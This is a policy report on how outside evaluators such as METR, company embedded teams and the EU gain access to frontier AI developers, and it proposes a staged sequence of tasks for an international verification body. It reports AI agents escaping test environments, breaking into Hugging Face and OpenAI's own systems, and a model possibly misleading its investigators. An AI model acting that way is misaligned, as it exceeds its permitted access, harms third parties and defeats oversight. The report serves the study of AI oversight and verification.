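OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. These dates left out similar behaviour in training since May, as well as the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for preventing another incident. OpenAI released its own 37-page report on the same day as the 91-page outside analysis, according to Fortune (2026), but METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand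 and did not check its claims.

Within those limits, access improved as the work went on. OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. METR noted in its drafts that the evidence was incomplete. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts.

METR then tested whether the larger set of transcripts was complete. It drew 100 random messages from the board the agents had used to communicate, and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI supplied both records, so the test can't rule out a careful forgery, but a company would have to falsify two large records consistently to pass it. An AI verification body could use the same method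 to compare job logs with network records.

The amount of material was a problem even with good access. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Suppose that they averaged two million each and that a person could read 20,000 an hour:

1,300 × 2,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years

METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. International inspectors would want to bring an analysis model from another developer, and the inspected company would have to let that model read its records.

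OpenAI could redact any unpublished information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. Readers can still follow the argument, but they have to trust METR's wording.

### Anthropic's redacted evidence

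METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. For the first, it read both redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further unpublished evidence (METR, 2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was also based on an unredacted copy. Such reviews let the public at least compare the company's published argument with an outsider's opinion of the full argument.

In a much deeper assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. Anthropic gave it data on training methods and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones. The evidence also included informal staff polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In the assessment, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving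 about twice as fast as before.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence in a table and marked what it could and couldn't discuss. In the redaction statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than ideal. It added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

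Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This argument is reasonable, since faster progress was the risk METR was investigating, but any company could use it to hide an embarrassing fact about its research.

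One solution would be for a second group of evaluators to read the unredacted file and say publicly whether they agree with the first. The company would have to trust more people, but readers would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement. A second review matters more when inspection is international, because China would be unlikely to accept an American non-profit's reading of evidence that no Chinese expert had seen.

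### Evaluators with desks inside the company

While that assessment was under way, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such access permanent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on frontier companies to slow the improvement of their models, citing the growing role of AI in AI research and the Hugging Face break-in. As a first step, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.

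Amodei cited banking as a precedent. In the United States, federal agencies keep teams of examiners at the largest banks to read internal documents, attend meetings and question managers. A bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, and an examiner who is there all year may notice a change before it appears in the accounts. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic calls the comparison imperfect.

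The comparison between METR and bank examiners is imperfect, mainly because of the law. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. They don't normally publish their findings, most of which the rules keep confidential. METR is in nearly the opposite position, with more freedom to tell the public what it finds but no power to make the company change anything.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that its first team of embedded evaluators, six METR employees, had started work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The team received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but it can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture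 because evaluators may also work with its competitors, though Clubic reports that it will try to share details in important cases. Other METR employees can't see the embedded team's work.

The publication terms are better than in the autumn assessment. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic had changed its position. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

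METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started at that level by reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The consultancy Accenture is also joining as an evaluator through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess, and Accenture will need to show how it meets that condition.

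Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks get bigger teams and rotating staff. Krell expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. They could still find serious problems, but if they report nothing on a subject, they might simply not have reached it.

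OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms and judges that they fall well short of Altman's promise:

- Apollo has a team of six for four months, studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
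- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. METR had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of some of OpenAI's own tests. It can't tell the public its results for models used only inside the company.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

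These projects are useful, but none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the first job Amodei gave to embedded evaluators. Three former OpenAI safety researchers said the company was retreating from its promise.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what an employee says in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and gives it a reason to answer. But if an employee is the only witness to a problem, Apollo can't publish their account unless OpenAI confirms it.

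Better access will not settle every disagreement. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There is no accepted way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to disprove.

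### The European Union's legal powers

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can require a company to supply documents. If these aren't enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including access to the source code.

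If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. The company can challenge these decisions in court, and the Commission must protect the company's trade secrets.

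This gives the Commission access that AISI and METR lack, since the developer can't end an evaluation over questions it dislikes. But the law applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. It exempts much research and testing before release, and AI used purely for national security. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was built for research and OpenAI did not intend to release it, so the company could argue that the law does not cover it. METR has no legal powers but has studied unreleased models at four companies.

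The Commission may soon have to test these limits. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, because both had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A company under investigation has more reason to consult its lawyers before answering a question than one that has invited a researcher in. The Commission may therefore get the documents it demands but fewer informal explanations of the kind that helped METR understand the documents it saw.

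The arrangements differ in who can say no:

| Evaluator | Who grants access | What it sees | Who controls publication | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | The company, by agreement | Unreleased models and some details of safeguards | The institute, within its agreement | The company; for AISI, Washington in practice |
| METR, four companies | Each company | Internal models, raw reasoning, unpublished information | METR, but companies control their own information | Any company, silently |
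| METR, Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Transcripts, messages and staff, but not the main model | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions | OpenAI |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk assessors see | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Anthropic, at some cost to its reputation |
| European Commission | EU law | Documents, models and source code | The Commission, protecting trade secrets | A court can overturn a decision |

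### Does goodwill soften the findings?

An evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to avoid offending its hosts, and METR admits that this affects its work. In the four-company report, it offered the option of a silent exit partly to maintain good relations, and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. At OpenAI, the investigators were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from calling in outsiders after an accident. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases.

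This pressure comes less from money than from METR's need for access to unreleased models, which donors can't provide. METR takes no payment from companies for its assessments and relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments raised in six months of 2026. METR does accept free use of companies' models, which it valued at roughly $400,000 for the OpenAI investigation.

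Yet METR has also published findings that were probably unwelcome to its hosts. In May 2026 it reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not "adequately" support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. The survey's sample size and wording were among its faults (METR, 2026). In November, when Anthropic was preparing to go public and its chief executive was calling for a slowdown, METR reported that the company was speeding up. Cotra then said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

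METR kept its access after the May criticism. Anthropic opened far more of its data three months later and gave METR desks in October. But Anthropic advertises its willingness to accept scrutiny, so it may tolerate criticism unusually well, and a company that fears criticism can avoid it by never inviting an evaluator. A company can also respond to criticism by agreeing to a narrower scope for the next evaluation, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the criticism was the reason.

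METR seems willing to publish a damaging result when the evidence is strong. The evidence suggests that pressure to maintain goodwill has less effect on a report's main conclusion than on which questions METR can ask, which borderline claims it includes and how hard it contests redactions. These effects matter a good deal for verification, because a party that is breaking a rule would try to keep the relevant question out of scope.

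Defenders of voluntary evaluations can reply that without them, nobody would know how to use stronger powers. Between 2023 and 2026, METR went from testing an early version of one model to working inside a company, and it developed redaction statements, checks on incomplete data and rules for keeping teams apart. It had two security near misses in 2026 and disclosed both. As far as METR (2026) could establish, neither exposed sensitive information. METR also brings these skills to governments by working with AISI and giving technical help to the EU's AI Office.

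Trust only partly explains the growth in access. As with the IAEA after Iraq, the largest increases followed a shock, in this case the Hugging Face break-in. METR already had the staff and methods to use the opportunity.

Legal powers would remove only some of the pressure on evaluators. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks, even though the banks could not expel them. People who share an office with their hosts for years can come to see problems as their hosts do. Rotating embedded staff would help, but some of what they had learned about the company would be lost.

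The EU's power to appoint independent experts could combine the two approaches. Someone who learned to read training records at Anthropic's invitation could later examine another developer's records on the Commission's orders, without that developer's permission. The expert's employer might still want an invitation from that developer the following year, so the Commission would have to ask about such plans before appointing the expert.

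## An order of tasks for an AI body

An international verification body would start without METR's invitations or the European Commission's legal powers. Its founders would have to choose a first task that governments would entrust to an unproven organisation, and decide what the body must show before it takes on more sensitive tasks.

### Two published plans

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes five phases for an International AI Agency. National AI security institutes first evaluate frontier models, then build a network for sharing data and testing together. Next, governments agree on common safety standards at AI summits. The agency then starts to monitor compliance, at first by checking companies' published documents against the rules and the institutes' findings. Trial inspections of data centres come last.

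The institutes have since done much of the work in the first two phases. Belfield leaves inspections until the end because they are politically difficult. The American drug industry, for example, lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Even in the last phase, inspectors might only check randomly chosen chips for tampering with built-in monitoring features.

Countries would have a strong reason to take part, because those that did not meet the agency's standards could not import the most advanced chips. But Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, so the agency might never inspect China, the country its members worry about most.

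Belfield puts the phases in order but sets no test for moving from one to the next. Harack and colleagues say openly that they do not solve the problem of designing phases that reassure every side. They do offer three techniques for making a change gradual:

- Cryptographic escrow. A state publishes a fingerprint of each entry in a list of data centres, with random digits added so that nobody can test guesses, and keeps the list itself secret. When it later reveals an entry, inspectors can check that it matches the fingerprint. The delay before disclosure could shrink over the years. The body would have to open some entries at random, because a list that nobody ever opens could be false.
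- Initial exemptions. A state keeps a few sites or computing jobs out of inspection at first, and the permitted number falls over time. Rivals would learn something from the number alone, such as roughly how much computing goes to the armed forces.
- Delegation. A neutral third party inspects first and the rival states take over later, or the other way round if no international body exists yet.

### Seven tasks and what each must prove

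The order of tasks in the table below and the evidence required at each gate are this report's synthesis; neither plan contains the sequence. The incident register comes from the scientists' letter of October 2026; the shared tests, declarations and data-centre visits from Belfield; the chip counts from Scher and Thiergart; the training-run checks mainly from Harack and colleagues; and the access inside companies from Amodei. The main principle is that the body should start with tasks where a leak would do the least harm and take on more sensitive ones as its record grows.

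| Task | Information held | Harm from a leak | Access needed | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident register | Reports of accidents and near misses | Embarrassment; attackers learn of unrepaired flaws | None; developers send reports | Rivals report their own incidents, including most of those known publicly |
| Shared test methods | Procedures and unpublished questions | Developers train models to pass | Public models | Teams from rival countries separately reach the same results |
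| Declarations of large data centres | Locations, owners and chip numbers | A list of targets for attack | A legal duty to report, but no entry | Declarations match chip sales, satellite images and electricity use |
| Chip counts on site | Exact counts, camera footage, site plans | Weaknesses in a site's security | Entry to data centres | Inspectors notice when a host secretly moves chips as a test |
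| Evaluations on the developer's own systems | Scores and some answers from unreleased models | Rivals learn of new abilities and weak safeguards | Use of the model, which stays with the developer | Inspectors notice when the developer swaps models as a test |
| Checks of declared training runs | Training plans and records | A rival can copy the method or the model | Sealed computers that re-run parts of the training | Inspectors catch specialists hired to cheat |
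| Continuing access inside companies | Much of what the staff know | Loss of methods and future plans | Desks, documents and interviews | None; the parties review the access regularly |

The incident register already has some political support. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). But the two governments did not explain what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, according to *Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. A new body could help by drafting those definitions. Reuters reported that the scientists wanted the register to become public eventually. Delaying publication would give developers time to fix the flaws described in the register.

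The body could also measure how complete its register is. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. One is a database of news, company announcements and research papers, which IAEA software updates twice a day and analysts check by hand. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. If this AI database listed 40 incidents and developers had reported 30 of them to the register, the register would hold about three-quarters of the incidents that become public, though perhaps a much smaller share of those that don't.

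Work on shared tests needs little more access. Belfield points out that if the institutes all adopt the same steps for a test and write them into national rules, they have in effect created an international standard. Procedures are safer to share than test questions. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep some evaluations secret even from one another. The body could write the common procedure and let each state bring its own questions, so that anyone who broke into the body's computers would not find them all.

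Voluntary cooperation probably stops being enough when the body asks for declarations of data centres. Krawec rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting by developers as medium, but rates that of detailed hardware inventories as low until there is a central body with the power to demand them. Governments would therefore have to make these declarations a legal duty at this point, even if the earlier tasks had gone well.

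The declarations could still start small. Belfield suggests that a minimal chip registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. China would have to supply equivalent reports for chips that these companies neither make nor own. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could combine sites with as few as 5,000 chips, so the size threshold for declaring a site may also have to fall.

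Chip counts come earlier here than in Belfield's plan because they need no new technology and reveal little. According to Harack and colleagues, an inspector learns almost nothing sensitive by walking past AI hardware but could learn a great deal by walking past advanced weapons. They therefore advise governments to build AI data centres away from military sites. AMC Insights (2026) proposes three grounds for a visit: an unexplained pattern of computing, a request from a member state, or a routine check of the largest facilities.

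Ranking tasks by political difficulty would give a different order, with model evaluations before chip counts. Companies already let outsiders test unreleased models, while no international body has a right to enter a data centre and count chips. If governments resisted the counts, the body could go ahead with the evaluations and return to the counts later, since neither task depends on the other.

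Checking a training run is much more intrusive. Harack and colleagues describe a training plan, which lists the data, algorithms and settings before the run starts, and a transcript, which records what happened during it. Inspectors also need a "proof of training", which is evidence that the training recorded in the transcript produced the finished model. They can get this by re-running parts of the training on computers that both sides trust. In the strictest version, the chips stay locked until inspectors have approved the plan.

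Anyone with the complete plan and enough chips could reproduce the model, so leaking the plan could do nearly as much damage as stealing the weights. Harack and colleagues suggest that an incomplete plan, such as the data without the algorithm, might be enough to check some rules. They leave open which rules, and the answer could greatly affect whether states agree.

The gate after this task requires testing against people determined to cheat. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a competition in which teams run real AI work on small clusters of chips under mock agreements. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The results would be better evidence than a demonstration in which everyone complied.

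Continuing access inside a company exposes the most information, but the evaluators' employer does not have to hold everything they learn. In an exercise described by METR (2026), external researchers tested Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic received the full report, while only some of METR's staff saw a redacted version. An international body could likewise keep the most sensitive findings out of its headquarters.

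### How much a clean record is worth

A company or government has reason to grant access for a given period, say three months, if:

benefit > leak probability × loss from a leak

Nobody knows the leak probability of a new body, so each party has to start with a guess and revise it. A Beta distribution is a standard way to do this. Beta(1,9) represents roughly the opinion of someone who has watched ten periods and seen one leak, and its average is 1/10, or 10%. Each further period without a leak adds one to the second number. After n such periods:

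estimated leak probability = 1 ÷ (10 + n)

If the loss from a leak would be 20 times the benefit of one period of access, the estimate has to fall below 1/20, so 10 + n must be greater than 20. That takes 11 clean periods, or just under three years. If the loss is 200 times the benefit, the party needs 191 clean periods, or almost 48 years.

These figures are illustrative. The starting estimate matters less than one might expect when the stakes are high. If the possible loss is 200 times the benefit, a friendly government that starts with an estimate of 1%, using Beta(1,99), would still want 101 clean periods before accepting the risk, while a suspicious one that starts at 50%, using Beta(1,1), would want 199.

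The calculation also assumes that every leak comes to light. If only half of them did, a period that looked clean would be weaker evidence, and the party would have to wait about twice as long. A known leak has a similar effect:

| | Periods needed if the loss is 20 times the benefit | Periods needed if it is 200 times |
|---|---|---|
| No leaks, and any leak would come to light | 11 | 191 |
| No known leaks, but half would stay hidden | About 22 | About 380 |
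| One known leak | 31 | 391 |

If the body could not detect leaks, the estimate would stay at 10% however long its record stayed clean. In practice, an organisation can rarely be certain that nothing has leaked. METR believes that neither of its two security incidents in 2026, one of them the theft of a key to public AI models, exposed anything sensitive. METR is probably right, but skilled intruders try to hide what they have accessed.

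Stronger attackers are a bigger problem. A body earns its early record by guarding information that few people want, such as an incident register, which an intelligence service may not bother to attack. Suppose 11 clean periods have lowered the estimated leak probability to 1/21, and the body then starts to hold training plans, which attract spies who succeed three times as often as earlier attackers did. The estimate rises to 3 × 1/21, or about 14%, which is higher than the 10% the body started with.

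According to IFP, well-resourced groups with state backing can already steal model weights from AI companies. Harack and colleagues advise assuming that any computer system has security flaws unless it has survived years or decades of extreme scrutiny. Before each sensitive task, the body should therefore pay people as capable as the spies it expects to face next to attack its systems, even if it has a good record on the previous task.

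Good behaviour alone is therefore unlikely to earn the body the most sensitive tasks soon enough to be useful. The possible loss also has to shrink. If sealed equipment, or a rule that the weights never leave the developer, cut the loss from 200 times the benefit to 20 times, the number of clean periods required would fall from 191 to 11.

Delay can also reduce the loss. IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months, so a year-old training record would be worth much less to a Chinese developer than a new one. A state could put the record in escrow and open it after twelve months. Inspectors would then discover a violation a year late. That might still deter a government that feared exposure, but it would not stop a dangerous model in the meantime.

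The other way to meet the condition is to raise the benefit. Belfield's offer of advanced chips would do this, and so would an accident that frightened governments into wanting to know what their rivals were building.

A defence ministry might reject the whole calculation, which treats one leak that does 200 units of damage as no worse than 200 leaks that do one unit each. A country that could lose a war through a single leak would not see them as equal. For military systems, even a very low probability of a leak might be too high.

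### Does AI move too fast for a sequence?

Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months, a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November, the head of the UN asked for safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

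Belfield notes that the IAEA was founded thirteen years before governments agreed on its model inspection agreement. A strict sequence of tasks for an AI body could take longer. Seven tasks have six gates between them, so if each gate required 11 clean quarters, the body would reach the last task after 66 quarters, or 16.5 years.

Much of that waiting is unnecessary, because most of the tasks don't depend on one another. Inspectors need declarations before they can count chips, and need the counts before they can judge whether a company has declared all its training runs. Separately, they need shared test methods before they evaluate models, and some practice evaluating them before they work inside companies. The incident register can start at any time. If the two sequences ran side by side, each with two gates, the total would fall to 22 quarters, or five and a half years, which is still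 too slow if Amodei is right about the next twelve months.

Engineers can also build the equipment for later tasks while inspectors work on the earlier ones. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with pilot projects, then having world-class specialists attack the designs, and only then manufacturing the equipment. This work is currently limited by a shortage of people and money. IFP says that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification for AI. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in research grants in 2024 for one leading approach, adding secure processors to AI chips.

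IFP recommends funding several approaches at once and building a pilot data centre where outsiders can verify all the work. It cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a related project, a small data centre secure enough to resist state hackers. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper published in June, proposes verification equipment that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres for use between rival states. It is a design for discussion, so nobody can yet say how well the equipment would resist a government determined to cheat.

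Governments could also agree now that inspectors may enter certain sites within days if a specified event occurs. IFP recommends "if-then" commitments of this kind for American companies and suggests possible thresholds, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. By the earlier calculation, if a crisis made access ten times as valuable, a task that had required 191 clean periods would need only 11, and a body that had spent three years on simpler work could begin at once.

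Such powers would need more preparation than a treaty clause. The agreement would have to say who decides that the event has happened, because the country with the most to hide would dispute it. It would also have to set an end date for the powers, or governments would fear that they might become permanent. The body would have to rehearse every year with real hosts. By early 2026, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which shows how hard a power can be to use after years of neglect.

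Amodei's plan goes further and starts with the most sensitive task, embedding evaluators. It leaves coordination between countries until the end, though he says the steps need not follow strictly in order. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also argued that because laws take time to pass, companies should set common standards in the meantime. Anthropic's first embedded team started work about a month after the essay appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that the White House accord encouraged similar steps at other companies.

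This shows that deep access can come quickly when the company chooses the evaluator. But METR had already spent years working with Anthropic, and both are American. A new international team with Chinese members would have neither advantage, and a leak to a rival state would do more harm than a leak to another company. Amodei's approach is probably the fastest way to learn what inspectors inside a company should look for, but it provides much less evidence about whether rivals would let each other's inspectors in.

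If governments wanted a reliable agreement immediately, IFP thinks they would probably need either large-scale inspections or a shutdown of data centres, with intelligence agencies doing much of the checking. They might accept this in an emergency, when waiting would do more harm than a leak. Urgency is therefore a good reason not to make every task wait for the one before, but a weaker reason to skip the gates that protect secrets. A body that skipped them would be just as likely to leak, and a major leak in its first year could end inspections.

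### When easy tasks replace hard ones

The opposite danger is that the body never gets beyond its early work. Its staff would become experts in registers and test procedures, and companies would happily cooperate with tasks that put little burden on them. A government could then point to its membership whenever anyone asked whether it was keeping to a limit on training runs. The early monitoring in Belfield's plan is open to this abuse. An agency that compares published policies with the rules can find out whether a company has written an adequate policy, but it learns little about whether the staff follow it.

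Sometimes a few easy checks really can do the work of a hard one. Harack and colleagues give the example of two independent checks, one of which a cheat would evade 20% of the time and the other 5% of the time:

chance of evading both = 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%

Inspectors might never need to see a training plan if two unobtrusive checks worked that well, but the checks would have to fail for different reasons. A secret data centre would escape both the declarations and the chip counts, so combining them would add little protection against it. Harack and colleagues also assume that a cheat must defeat both checks, which would not be true of a rule that only one check covered.

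The founding agreement could make it harder to stop at the easy tasks. It could schedule a review of each gate, perhaps every two years. If the body had met the conditions for the next task and a member still refused it, the agreement could require that member to publicly explain why. The body could also spend a fixed share of its budget, such as a fifth, on preparing for work it does not yet have permission to do. This would keep some of its staff interested in the harder problems and give it people to send if a crisis suddenly brought that permission.

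A body that only ever ran the incident register would still be useful, because developers could learn from one another's accidents. But treating its work as proof of compliance would be harmful. The body should refuse to certify that a country is complying with a limit on training runs until inspectors have checked those runs. It could publish the number of chips it has counted and the number of chip-hours it cannot explain, and leave governments to judge how much risk remains.

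## Which governments and companies would have to agree

Which governments and companies have to trust a verification body depends on how it is set up. If American and Chinese inspectors check each other's data centres, only the American and Chinese governments have to believe the findings. An agency open to every country has to satisfy nearly 200 governments, most of which have no frontier AI developer in their country. If a body only audits national regulators, companies may never meet its staff, but each government has to let foreigners judge its laws.

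Only a few governments and companies can grant the access that matters. Most leading developers are American or Chinese. The six American companies that signed the White House accord were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to a Reuters story on the Azerbaijani news site Report. Taiwan matters too because the chipmaker TSMC is based there. Taiwan is not a UN member, but the IAEA does inspect its nuclear plants. Any of the companies can refuse inspectors while access is voluntary, but once a law requires them to grant it, the decision belongs mainly to their governments.

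### Two powers, a club or the whole world

The most detailed plan for a US-China arrangement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work on AI smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks, banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and approving and monitoring those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers had built tamper-resistant monitoring devices.

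Neither power would have to trust this technical body completely, because the agreement also protects each country's own intelligence gathering. If the Americans doubted a report on a Chinese data centre, they could compare it with their own evidence. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that few governments have to approve a change in the rules. But with only two members, each could presumably block a decision against itself. Other countries would gain security and access to AI infrastructure by joining, and could face sanctions if they refused. India or Brazil might reasonably object to obeying rules that two other countries wrote.

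A club of allied institutes could start sooner, since the network of AI security institutes already runs joint tests. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) expect allies to share secrets more readily and to accept one another's judgement when they can't share, but expect countries outside the club to see its standards as less legitimate. China would probably be outside the club, so the club could not inspect Chinese developers. Even its access to American models would depend on Washington, which kept Britain's AISI from accessing new ones for several weeks in 2026.

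A treaty agency open to all countries would have the best claim to represent the world, but it would also be the hardest to negotiate. The five official nuclear powers could support the IAEA partly because it was meant to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but an AI agency would have to inspect the countries that lead in AI. Trager and colleagues think such inspections would probably spread technical secrets. They also consider referral to the UN Security Council too slow and too political for AI, and any of the council's five permanent members could veto a penalty.

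One government can hold up a treaty even during negotiations. In 1996 the test-ban talks stalled because they required consensus. The Lowy Institute recalls that Australia got around this by taking the text straight to the UN General Assembly. This got the treaty adopted but did not bring it into force.

The founders could offer leading countries extra influence to persuade them to join. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and other organisations weight votes by economic size. Trager and colleagues accept some loss of fairness in order to include powerful states. This drawback would be more serious for an AI body, because the countries with extra influence would also be the ones most in need of inspection.

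### Certifying regulators instead of inspecting companies

Trager and colleagues prefer a fourth form, modelled on the agencies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. It would work in four steps:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards.
2. Each country turns the standards into law. It might license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
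3. The organisation checks that the laws meet the standards and that the regulator can enforce them.
4. Members refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips.

In a stricter version, a country has to write the trade ban into its own law before it can be certified. It then enforces the ban by default, and a government that wants to exempt a friendly country has to change the law first. The weakness is that if a country with a large market left, others might follow.

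In shipping, for example, countries enforce international rules without an international police force. The International Maritime Organization audits governments but can't punish them. Ports in other countries can detain or turn away ships from a state that fails its audit, which gives shipowners a reason to want better regulation at home.

The main attraction for the United States and China is that no foreign inspector would see a company's weights or training methods. But writing the organisation's standards could still put some secrets at risk. Suppose a company found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would then be ten times too high, but explaining why would alert competitors. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a lower limit without giving the reason. Other members would have to take the recommendation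 on trust, and some would suspect a trick to slow them down.

Certification also requires rivals to trust each other's regulators. Hans Blix, when he headed the IAEA, compared such self-inspection to a building's owner certifying its lift. Under the plan, a government could invite the organisation to inspect companies directly, which would help small countries that can't afford their own experts. But the United States and China, where inspection matters most, would be the least likely to invite it. The plan also covers only civilian AI. China could learn from certification whether the United States had adequate rules, but not whether a particular American training run had broken them.

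The body may also have little domestic AI regulation to certify. Trager and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the leading countries would start regulating advanced AI at home. President Trump has since argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulations, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. If the United States failed its audit, members would have to ban products built on many of the world's best models, which few governments would be willing to do.

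The four forms compare roughly as follows:

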